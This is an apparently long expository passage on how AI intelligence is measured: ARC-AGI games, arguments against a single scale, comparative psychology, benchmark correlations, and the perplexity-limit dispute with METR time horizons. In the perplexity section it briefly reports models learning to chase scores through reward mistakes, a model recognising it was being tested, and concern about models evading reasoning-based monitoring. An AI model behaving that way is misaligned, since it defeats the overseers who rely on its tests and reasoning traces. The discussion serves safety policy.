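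ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses games instead. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the scoring at launch divided a good first-time human player's number of moves on each level by the AI's and squared the result. An AI that needed 100 moves where the person needed 10 got 1%, and one that needed fewer than the person got no bonus. People had solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

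The last column of this table comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which covers models up to 20 November 2026.

| Test | Format | Early result | Best model in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Grid puzzles | No promising method (2019) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder grid puzzles | 24% (2025 contest) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | 0.37% (March 2026) | 100% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra holds or shares the top score on all three. Contest entries, which must run offline, have also improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the latest winner solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

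The score of 100% depends on software that lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In that setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 81.2%. Chollet considers both kinds of setup fair. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out only software made specially for the test or containing knowledge about it.

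That rule matters because developers can also raise a system's ARC score through task-specific design and training. With a hand-built aid, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the aid's designers knew, but 0% on one they didn't. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small program that the company designed around coloured grids and trained only on ARC data. The program solved about 76% of the public puzzles in ARC's first set and about 17% in the second.

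Large models may also have had relevant practice. When Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the ARC-AGI-3 record to 30.2% in July 2026, the researcher Guanghan Ning tested it on a private set of similar games. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model improved much less on these, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thought the results were consistent with Anthropic having trained the model on that type of game, though his test couldn't show whether it had.

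Costs have also fallen. On the first set of puzzles, OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 cost about $12, largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel. By mid-2026, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.5% on the first set for $2.33 per puzzle and 72.1% on the second for $2.74.

The games still cost much more for AI than for people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a run in September 2026 cost about $19,000 and scored 99.9%. Since there are only 135 games, that is at least $139 per game. Human testers cost about $18 for each game they completed. Most of that pays for their time, and the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The AI prices measure computing, so they are closer to Yudkowsky's division of optimization power by resources than to Chollet's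 formula.

### When fast learning wins

Chollet's measure is a poor predictor of who will win once both sides have finished learning. The three card players had very different scores but played equally well. OpenAI Five needed far more practice than any human player but still beat the best of them. Its slow learning mattered only when opponents tried something unfamiliar.

How much slow learning matters depends on how hard experience is to get. Suppose the auction house switches to sealed bids, and the collector needs three auctions to adjust while the program needs 5,000. With one sale a week, the program would take about 96 years to learn from real auctions. But if its developers can simulate 5,000 realistic sales overnight, it will be ready for the second sale, before the collector. Slow learning is therefore a minor handicap in chess, which a computer can simulate perfectly, but a serious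 one in a new kind of war or financial crisis, where nobody knows how to build an accurate simulation. If the new situation arises only once and is over in minutes, neither side can learn much, so the result depends on how well their existing knowledge happens to fit.

We also have to decide what counts as the learner. Chollet distinguishes between the learning system and the *skill program* it produces, a frozen copy of what the system can do at one task. Someone who faces only the frozen program can look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. If the developers are watching and retrain the program every night, the opponent is effectively the whole company, and the outcome depends on whether people find new weaknesses faster than the company can fix them.

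A language model's measured efficiency depends on when we start counting its experience. If we start with the untrained network, all the relevant information in its vast training text counts as experience, and the network looks very inefficient. If we start with the trained model, that information counts as priors, and only what happens during the new task counts as experience. The second view is usually more useful for a conflict, because the model has finished training by the time the conflict starts, just as people already have decades of experience.

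A system can learn quickly even if its training was slow. ARC Prize compared GPT-6 Astra with about 500 members of the public who had tried the games. In the setup that preserved its reasoning, the model used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. The comparison was demanding because the median included only people who had completed the level. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to continue to distinguish people from AI. While playing in the standard setup, the model invented a compact notation to keep track of objects, rules and plans.

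Learning within a task requires memory, which depends partly on the software around the model. The standard setup originally discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. No leading model had got past the first level of one game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense older material. An opponent who judged it by its earlier games would have badly underestimated it.

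The games are still much simpler than most conflicts. Their rules are fixed, the same move always has the same effect, and no opponent tries to mislead the player. In an auction, the collector could drop out at $100 in ten sales of cheap maps, so that a fast-learning program learns to bid no more than $101. The collector could then win the valuable map for $102. This trick would not work on a program that needed thousands of auctions to change its bidding.

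## Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single scale

The measures of Legg and Hutter, Yudkowsky and Chollet each depend on a debatable choice of reference machine, baseline, or scope of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think no better formula will remove such choices. They argue that minds differ in too many ways for anyone to rank them all on a single scale of intelligence.

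Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept a fairly ordinary definition of intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. The difficulty is in combining performance across that range into a single score. To do this, we would have to list every type of task, decide how much each one counts, and score a system on all of them. One set of choices, which they call Model X, might give the system an intelligence of 3.56. But they say there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

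Even the list of abilities to compare is a choice. If we split arithmetic into addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and count every item equally, arithmetic counts four times as much as it did as a single item.

"Human level" isn't a fixed point on the scale either. People once regarded chess as a pinnacle of human thought, but stopped when machines mastered it. Humans also succeed in only a narrow range of environments, which excludes the deep sea and midair. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that putting a language model on a server in the desert without power and then calling it unintelligent might be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for our poor skills in the water.

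Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, so some comparisons have the same result however we weight different abilities. They also say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that those abilities are only weakly correlated. Researchers can measure these correlations.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence *familiar* to the degree that it is like ours, and *strange* to the degree that it is not. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. The Turing test measures only outward familiarity, and only in conversation. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate. An AI system has no such needs, and evolution didn't shape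 it, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider it the strangest intelligence we have met.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of *savant systems*, which far exceed people at some things and fall well below them at others. Schneider counts chatbots among them. Developers would have to make chatbots worse at many tasks for their abilities to match an ordinary person's, so AI may never pass through a humanlike stage. Anyone waiting for that stage as a warning that superintelligence is near could be caught off guard.

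Someone could accept all this and still believe in a single scale, since hikers who climb a mountain by different routes all pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that intelligence, unlike a mountain, has no well-defined summit and no three-quarter mark.

Minds very different from ours should make mistakes that seem strange to us. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program then gives it a completely wrong label. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed experimentally that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, though critics had taken the errors as proof that such programs don't understand what they are looking at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general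 intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a system could fail bizarrely at one task and still have outstanding general intelligence, and that one excellent result doesn't show that it has broad abilities. For example, a high IQ score may go along with other abilities in humans, but that doesn't show that it would in an AI system.

### Macphail's goldfish

Animal psychologists had a similar argument in the 1980s. Euan Macphail, of the University of York, reviewed the experiments on vertebrates and found none that demonstrated a difference in intelligence between non-human species. In the 1985 paper *Vertebrate Intelligence*, Macphail rejects the explanations that researchers had misread the data or asked the wrong questions, and proposes the *null hypothesis* that these animals don't differ in intellect, either in kind or in degree.

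Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, explains why an animal's failure at a task is weak evidence about its intelligence. The animal may not want the reward enough, see the signal well, or have the hands the task requires. Psychologists call these *contextual variables*, and nobody can equalize them across species, since it makes no sense to ask whether a goldfish is as hungry as a rat. Experimenters can repeat the test at many levels of hunger and see whether the goldfish always fails, but this takes a long time, and they had rarely done it when Macphail wrote.

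In one experiment, rats ran down an alley for 256 food pellets. When the reward dropped to 16, they slowed down abruptly and ran even more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16, as if they were disappointed. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to 4 kept swimming just as fast. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman inferred that rats form expectations and fish don't. But in one of his later experiments, goldfish learned to associate a colour with the direction of a line, the kind of learning he had said expectations consist of. And when the reward in the alley is sugar water, rats don't react to a weaker solution the way they did to fewer pellets. The original contrast may therefore have come from the type of reward or the way the experimenters measured the response.

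Macphail made an exception for humans, whose superiority he attributed to an inborn capacity for language.

Most of the commentaries published with the 1987 article were negative. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (2021), an editorial introducing new papers on Macphail's claims, reports that two neuroscientists called the null hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". Thomas made a fairer complaint in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*. Macphail wanted consistent reports of failure before accepting that a species lacked an ability, but journals seldom publish failures.

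Later researchers were more sympathetic to Macphail. Virtually all the papers in the 2021 collection agreed with him that animals don't differ in kind, though most held that they differ in degree, for example in how quickly they solve a problem. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) makes the same distinction. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) uses studies of birds to argue that intelligence does vary between species. So few researchers still defend the strong claim, but the warning about failures has held up well.

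This applies to AI too. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did far better at the ARC-AGI-3 games once its software stopped discarding its reasoning. During a conflict, it makes no difference whether an opponent fails for lack of intelligence or for lack of hands. The reason matters for the next conflict, because a pigeon's lack of hands is permanent, while a developer can change an AI's settings overnight.

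### A proof and a neon sign

Two results from November 2026 show how uneven AI's abilities are. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after running several independent checking programs.

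Four days after the proof came out, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 544 questions that most people find easy, and released about a fifth of them. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

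The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When a family of question variants counted as correct only if a model got every variant right on every try, their average fell to 85.8%. When one success in four tries was enough, they scored 100%, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

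These figures don't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models get wrong. They included an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year failed it at least once in four tries, and if reviewers thought a failure would look absurd. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also notes that models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months.

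AI can also do better than people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgment, including how things would look after something has moved. GPT-6 Astra was right on 94.2% of questions about relations such as which object is closer, and people on 87.2%. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another, the model scored 85.6% and people 71.3%. These gaps are approximate because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. When a movement changed which object was in front, people were right only 54% of the time, and every time they were wrong, they gave the answer that had been correct before the movement.

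An ability that looks like one item on a list can turn out to be several, with people better at some and machines better at others. This is good evidence for Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point that people choose what goes on the list.

### Do the scores move together?

If models that do well on one test also do well on the others, a single number may summarize a model's performance even though nobody can justify the exact weight given to each test. The research group Epoch AI compared 17 standard tests and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The median was still 0.68 for pairs that test different kinds of skill. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two tests with a correlation of 0.73 put two randomly chosen models in opposite orders a little less than a quarter of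 the time.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that all 28 pairs of eight tests were positively correlated. Psychologists see the same pattern in people and describe it with a general factor called *g*. They find it by factor analysis, a method for identifying a few hidden quantities that could explain the scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 language models on ten tests, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

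That is a strong reply, but some of the agreement comes from the choice of tests and models. According to the same analysis, many current tests measure much the same thing. Epoch AI adds that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, but height is a poor guide to which ten-year-old knows more words.

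Researchers don't agree on the number of factors, either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one study of 29 models that found three factors, and another that found two: a general factor accounting for 65.6% of the variation and a more specific one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a large general component and a much smaller one that is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the smaller component are good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

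Models released at about the same time can have very different strengths. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding models on about 100 software tasks. The scores of the top two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were only moderately correlated across tasks (0.42). Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six.

All these correlations are among AI models, which developers build in similar ways and train on similar text, so they don't show whether the same factor also applies to people. An AI system may prove the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had managed in over 160 years, yet misread the colours on a neon sign, which most people can read. A single number is probably a good way to compare this year's models with last year's, but a much worse way to compare either with a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is about minds in general,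 so these findings do little to weaken it.

### Ranking without weights

If one mind is at least as good as another at everything, and better at something, it ranks higher however we weight the different abilities. Comparing minds this way gives a *partial ranking*, which orders some pairs of minds and leaves others unordered. Macphail used the same idea when he wrote that we could reasonably call one species more intelligent than another if it could solve a wider range of problems.

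Suppose that two bidding programs and a human map specialist have these scores out of ten:

| | Guessing a rival's limit | Timing bids | Spotting forgeries | Average, equal weights | Average, forgeries count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New program | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Old program | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Specialist | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

The new program ranks above the old one because no set of weights puts the old one ahead. This method can't rank the new program against the specialist, because the leader changes with the weights. With equal weights, the new program leads 7.0 to 6.0, but if spotting forgeries counts triple, the specialist leads 7.2 to 6.6.

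Real models often come close to the first case. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks that involved translating advanced mathematics into Lean. In 30 of the 36 possible pairs, the model with the higher total solved at least 95% of the tasks that the other one solved. In the median pair, the weaker model solved only two tasks that the stronger one didn't. But these tasks all involve the same kind of work, and one mind is less likely to be ahead on every ability when the list of abilities is longer. If two minds were equally likely to be ahead on each ability, independently of the rest, the chance that one of them was ahead on all of them would be one in four with three abilities and one in 512 with ten. Correlations between abilities raise that chance, which is another reason they matter.

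A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would outperform humans at almost everything, so almost any weighting of abilities would rank it above us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think savant systems are much more likely. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from ours. That may be true for a while, but a different design doesn't guarantee it. For example, a pocket calculator works nothing like an abacus, yet it is better at every kind of arithmetic an abacus can do.

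In a conflict, only the abilities that help someone win need to count, so we can also shorten the list. If an expert has certified every map in the sale, spotting forgeries no longer matters. The new program is then at least as good as the old one at both remaining skills, and the old program beats the specialist at both, so we can rank all three without weighting the skills. Similarly, we can ignore fine cooking, the only thing Fox's machine is bad at, because it doesn't help anyone conquer the earth.

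But the opponents may not agree to compete on the same short list of skills. A specialist who keeps losing certified sales can switch to uncertified ones or challenge the certificates in court. The list should therefore include skill at choosing where to compete, which is hard to test in advance.

A conflict can also make one odd failure matter far more than it does for judging general intelligence, because an opponent can exploit it repeatedly, as people have done with strong Go programs. Rare, unpredictable failures are much harder to exploit. A single outstanding ability can be just as decisive. A program that could break into the auction house's computers and read everyone's maximum bid could win without being good at anything else.

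## The dispute over perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies should limit how smart their systems become relative to people. Such a limit needs a measure of intelligence. OpenAI suggested *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts text, and called it "our closest approximation of model IQ". Anthropic objected within days that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that intelligence fits on any single scale, but a rough scale might still be good enough to set a limit.

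### Predicting the next piece of text

A language model reads text in pieces called *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, *pretraining*, developers adjust the model until it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow in a huge collection of text. Later, they use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as they want.

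The *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Apart from the sign, this is the scoring rule that encouraged the weather forecaster to answer honestly. Perplexity is *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of the loss. Suppose an older and a newer model are scored on the same four-token passage.

| Token | Older model's probability | Older model's loss | Newer model's probability | Newer model's loss |
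|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 2.08 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 1.21 | | 0.70 |

The older model's perplexity is 3.36, which means its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 3.36 equally likely tokens. The newer model's perplexity is 2.02.

Prediction can require a lot of knowledge. Understanding a proof, for example, helps in predicting its last line. A good predictor can also store text in fewer bits, which connects perplexity with the program lengths in Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure.

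### OpenAI's proposal

On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published the company's figures for loss, also known as log-perplexity, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The models' abilities changed enormously with these seemingly small improvements. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and models with a loss below 0.8 became powerful in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki expects more such changes between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be. Yudkowsky remarked that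 nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. So we may be able to predict from a falling loss that new abilities are coming, but not which ones.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions, also asks how much of the link between loss and mathematical ability is causal. Both have improved over time, as has almost everything else about these models.

Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits for the loss and other measurements, and promise not to go beyond them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. They would then agree on the next limits. One possible condition for moving to the next limits is a replacement for today's method of monitoring, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI says the limits could be relaxed as safety methods improve and "as human capabilities grow".

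There may not be much time to settle this dispute. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for the evaluation group METR. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one.

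Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses of perplexity. One is that companies can't easily compare their results, because they use different test texts, train on different mixtures of data, and split text into tokens differently. For example, the newer model in the table gave the whole four-token passage a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.06, so its average loss per token was 0.70. If another company's model gave the passage the same probability but split it into two tokens, its loss would be 1.41, although neither model predicted the text better.

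Companies can solve the token problem by dividing by the text's length in bytes instead of its number of tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested this when Microsoft published its MAI-2 base model's score of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft could compare the two scores directly because it had OpenAI's permission to use the text and splits it into tokens the same way as OpenAI.

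Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Pachocki tracks it because improvements in perplexity have tended to bring new abilities. Even this link depends on which text is used to measure it. He notes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to what they could do, given what OpenAI had trained them on.

The lowest possible loss is also unknown, though it must be above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible value is 0.60, but only a sixth if it is 0.28. Pachocki expects that as loss nears its lowest possible value, small improvements in perplexity will accompany large gains in intelligence.

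The remaining weakness Mowshowitz identifies in perplexity is the most serious one for treating it as a limit on AI. Perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Anyone who treated perplexity as IQ would have concluded that the models had barely improved in that time.

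### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this the centre of the company's response on December 4, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

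*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reproduces his main comparison. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines results on many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
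| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different texts, so the Claude figures aren't comparable with the others.)

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places, and the last scores 10.5 points above the first. In both cases, most of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

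GPT-4.5 is a worse problem for the proposal, because it predicts text better than o3 but is less capable. If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Someone could defend the limit by distinguishing what a model can do now from what developers could get out of it later. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length but hadn't done the same for GPT-4.5, which might have overtaken o3 with that training. Pachocki describes development in roughly this way, with pretraining creating abilities and later methods drawing them out. On this view, a limit on loss restricts the abilities that later methods have to work with. But an opponent faces the finished system, so the capability score matters more for judging who would win a conflict.

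The relation between loss and capability also changes over time. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss has been falling roughly four to ten times faster since the start of 2026, but capability scores haven't accelerated comparably.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that companies could easily game the measure. To stay within the limit, a company would need a high measured loss. It could raise the loss without weakening the finished product by changing how it adjusts the model at the end of pretraining, adding other goals to the training, or using a test text whose format doesn't match the training data. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would barely hurt its business. A company could lower its score on a capability index only by making its product worse or lying about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch that lie than an inflated loss.

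A limit that applied only to pretraining would also push companies towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks that could be more dangerous, since a mistake in the rewards can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, its larger recent models misbehaved less than its smaller ones, with average scores for misaligned behaviour of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

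OpenAI has a reason for preferring loss that these objections don't fully answer. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects the AI systems that monitor these models to improve too. Loss may be a better guide for a limit meant mainly to keep models monitorable than for one meant to restrict overall ability.

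Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including capability scores taken after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and each company would wait a while before using a new model to help build the next one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks monitoring and AI's share of the work of building new models deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

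The computing power used in training, an older basis for limits, has also become less reliable. Some American laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, needed fewer than that because training methods had greatly improved.

### Where people come on the scale

OpenAI's proposal refers to people, but Pachocki's figures are all for language models. If we used perplexity to set a limit relative to people, we would also need to know how well people predict text.

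In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested this in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*. In one experiment, people guessed the next token. In another, the researchers estimated people's perplexity by asking how likely one candidate token was compared with another, since nobody can write down probabilities for tens of thousands of possible tokens. In both experiments, people did consistently worse than even small language models, such as the smallest version of GPT-3.

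That model was far less capable than people at almost everything else. If perplexity measured intelligence in both, machines would have surpassed us before ChatGPT existed. A rule that AI must not exceed human level on perplexity would have banned programs that could barely hold a conversation, and a rule that let AI exceed human level by a certain amount would use a meaningless baseline.

People might get better at predicting tokens with practice, since the task is unfamiliar to them, while a model does almost nothing else during pretraining. OpenAI's test text would also skew the comparison, because an engineer who had written some of the company's code would predict it far better than an equally intelligent stranger. But neither more practice nor a fairer text would solve the main problem, which is that skill at predicting tokens matches general ability much less closely when models are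 compared with people than when they are compared with each other.

So companies could still agree to stop at 0.70, but they would need some other method to find out how far their systems were ahead of people.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The capability scores in Kaplan's comparison come from a method that Epoch AI published in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a single score that combines almost 40 tests. The method assumes that a model's result on a test follows the equation

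score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply the test separates models of similar capability. The *logistic curve*, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number into a score between 0 and 1.

If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, one two units above scores 88%, and one a unit below scores 27%. On an equally difficult test with an α of 2, the same models would score 50%, 98% and 12%. Epoch AI knows only the scores, so it looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results. This lets it compare models that took different tests, as long as enough tests overlap.

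The index has the opposite strengths to perplexity. It reflects everything developers do to a model, including reinforcement learning, but they can measure it only after they have built the model. Developers can also prepare their models for particular tests, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the index overestimates some models as a result. Epoch AI runs some tests itself to reduce the effect of companies publishing only their best results, and it requires at least four results before it scores a model.

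The best public score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If Anthropic's points are roughly equal to Epoch AI's, the 12 points between GPT-4.5 and o3 amount to most of a year's progress. Anthropic and Epoch AI give o3 similar scores, 149 and 147. But Anthropic adds hundreds of tests, most of them its own, and according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

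On Anthropic's version, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. An unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3. Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in the public one, so the small gap between the two companies' released models may not mean much.

None of these numbers is for a person. Epoch AI could give people the same tests and estimate a value of C for them, but the equation assumes that the same tests are hard for everyone, and people and models find different tests hard.

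### Time horizons

METR's *time horizon* comes closest to a measure in human terms. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

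Here *t* is the time a task takes people and *h* is the model's time horizon. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures how long people took, and the model may finish much faster.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 20 hours, and α is 0.6 for each doubling of the task's length. It would then complete about 35% of 40-hour tasks, and 80% of tasks that take about four hours. A horizon of 20 hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably finish half a week's work.

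Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

The doubling time is more certain than the 27 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could really be about 12 hours or about 62. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR had left out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

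People also attempt METR's tasks, so they can have a time horizon too. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, puts it at about an hour and a half for METR's human testers. People with the right background and enough time can do longer jobs than that, so the figure depends heavily on who the testers are and how long they keep trying. On tasks taken from METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its outside testers. If METR had timed its engineers instead, a ten-hour task would have counted as a one-hour task.

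A time horizon also applies only to the kind of task tested. Models did much worse on the tasks in METR's update that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

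Real work seems harder for AI than METR's checkable tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. With the α in the example above, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete a three-hour task about 87% of the time. Success depended on the kind of work as well as its length. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

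In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that forecasts from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. There is good support for the overstatement, but it is less certain that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's agents have also improved quickly. Between March and October, their success rate doubled on the two-to-four-hour tasks and rose from 13% to 35% on the four-to-eight-hour tasks.

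### More, but by how much?

OpenAI asks how far AI should exceed human intelligence. To answer in numbers, we need an *interval scale*, on which a ten-point difference is the same size anywhere on the scale. An *ordinal scale* gives only the order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the runner-up may be a hand's width or a lap behind the winner.

Gregory Lewis argues that we have no interval scale for AI capability. If one student gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better without knowing how the score relates to mathematical ability at every point on the scale. We usually don't know how AI scores relate to capability in this way.

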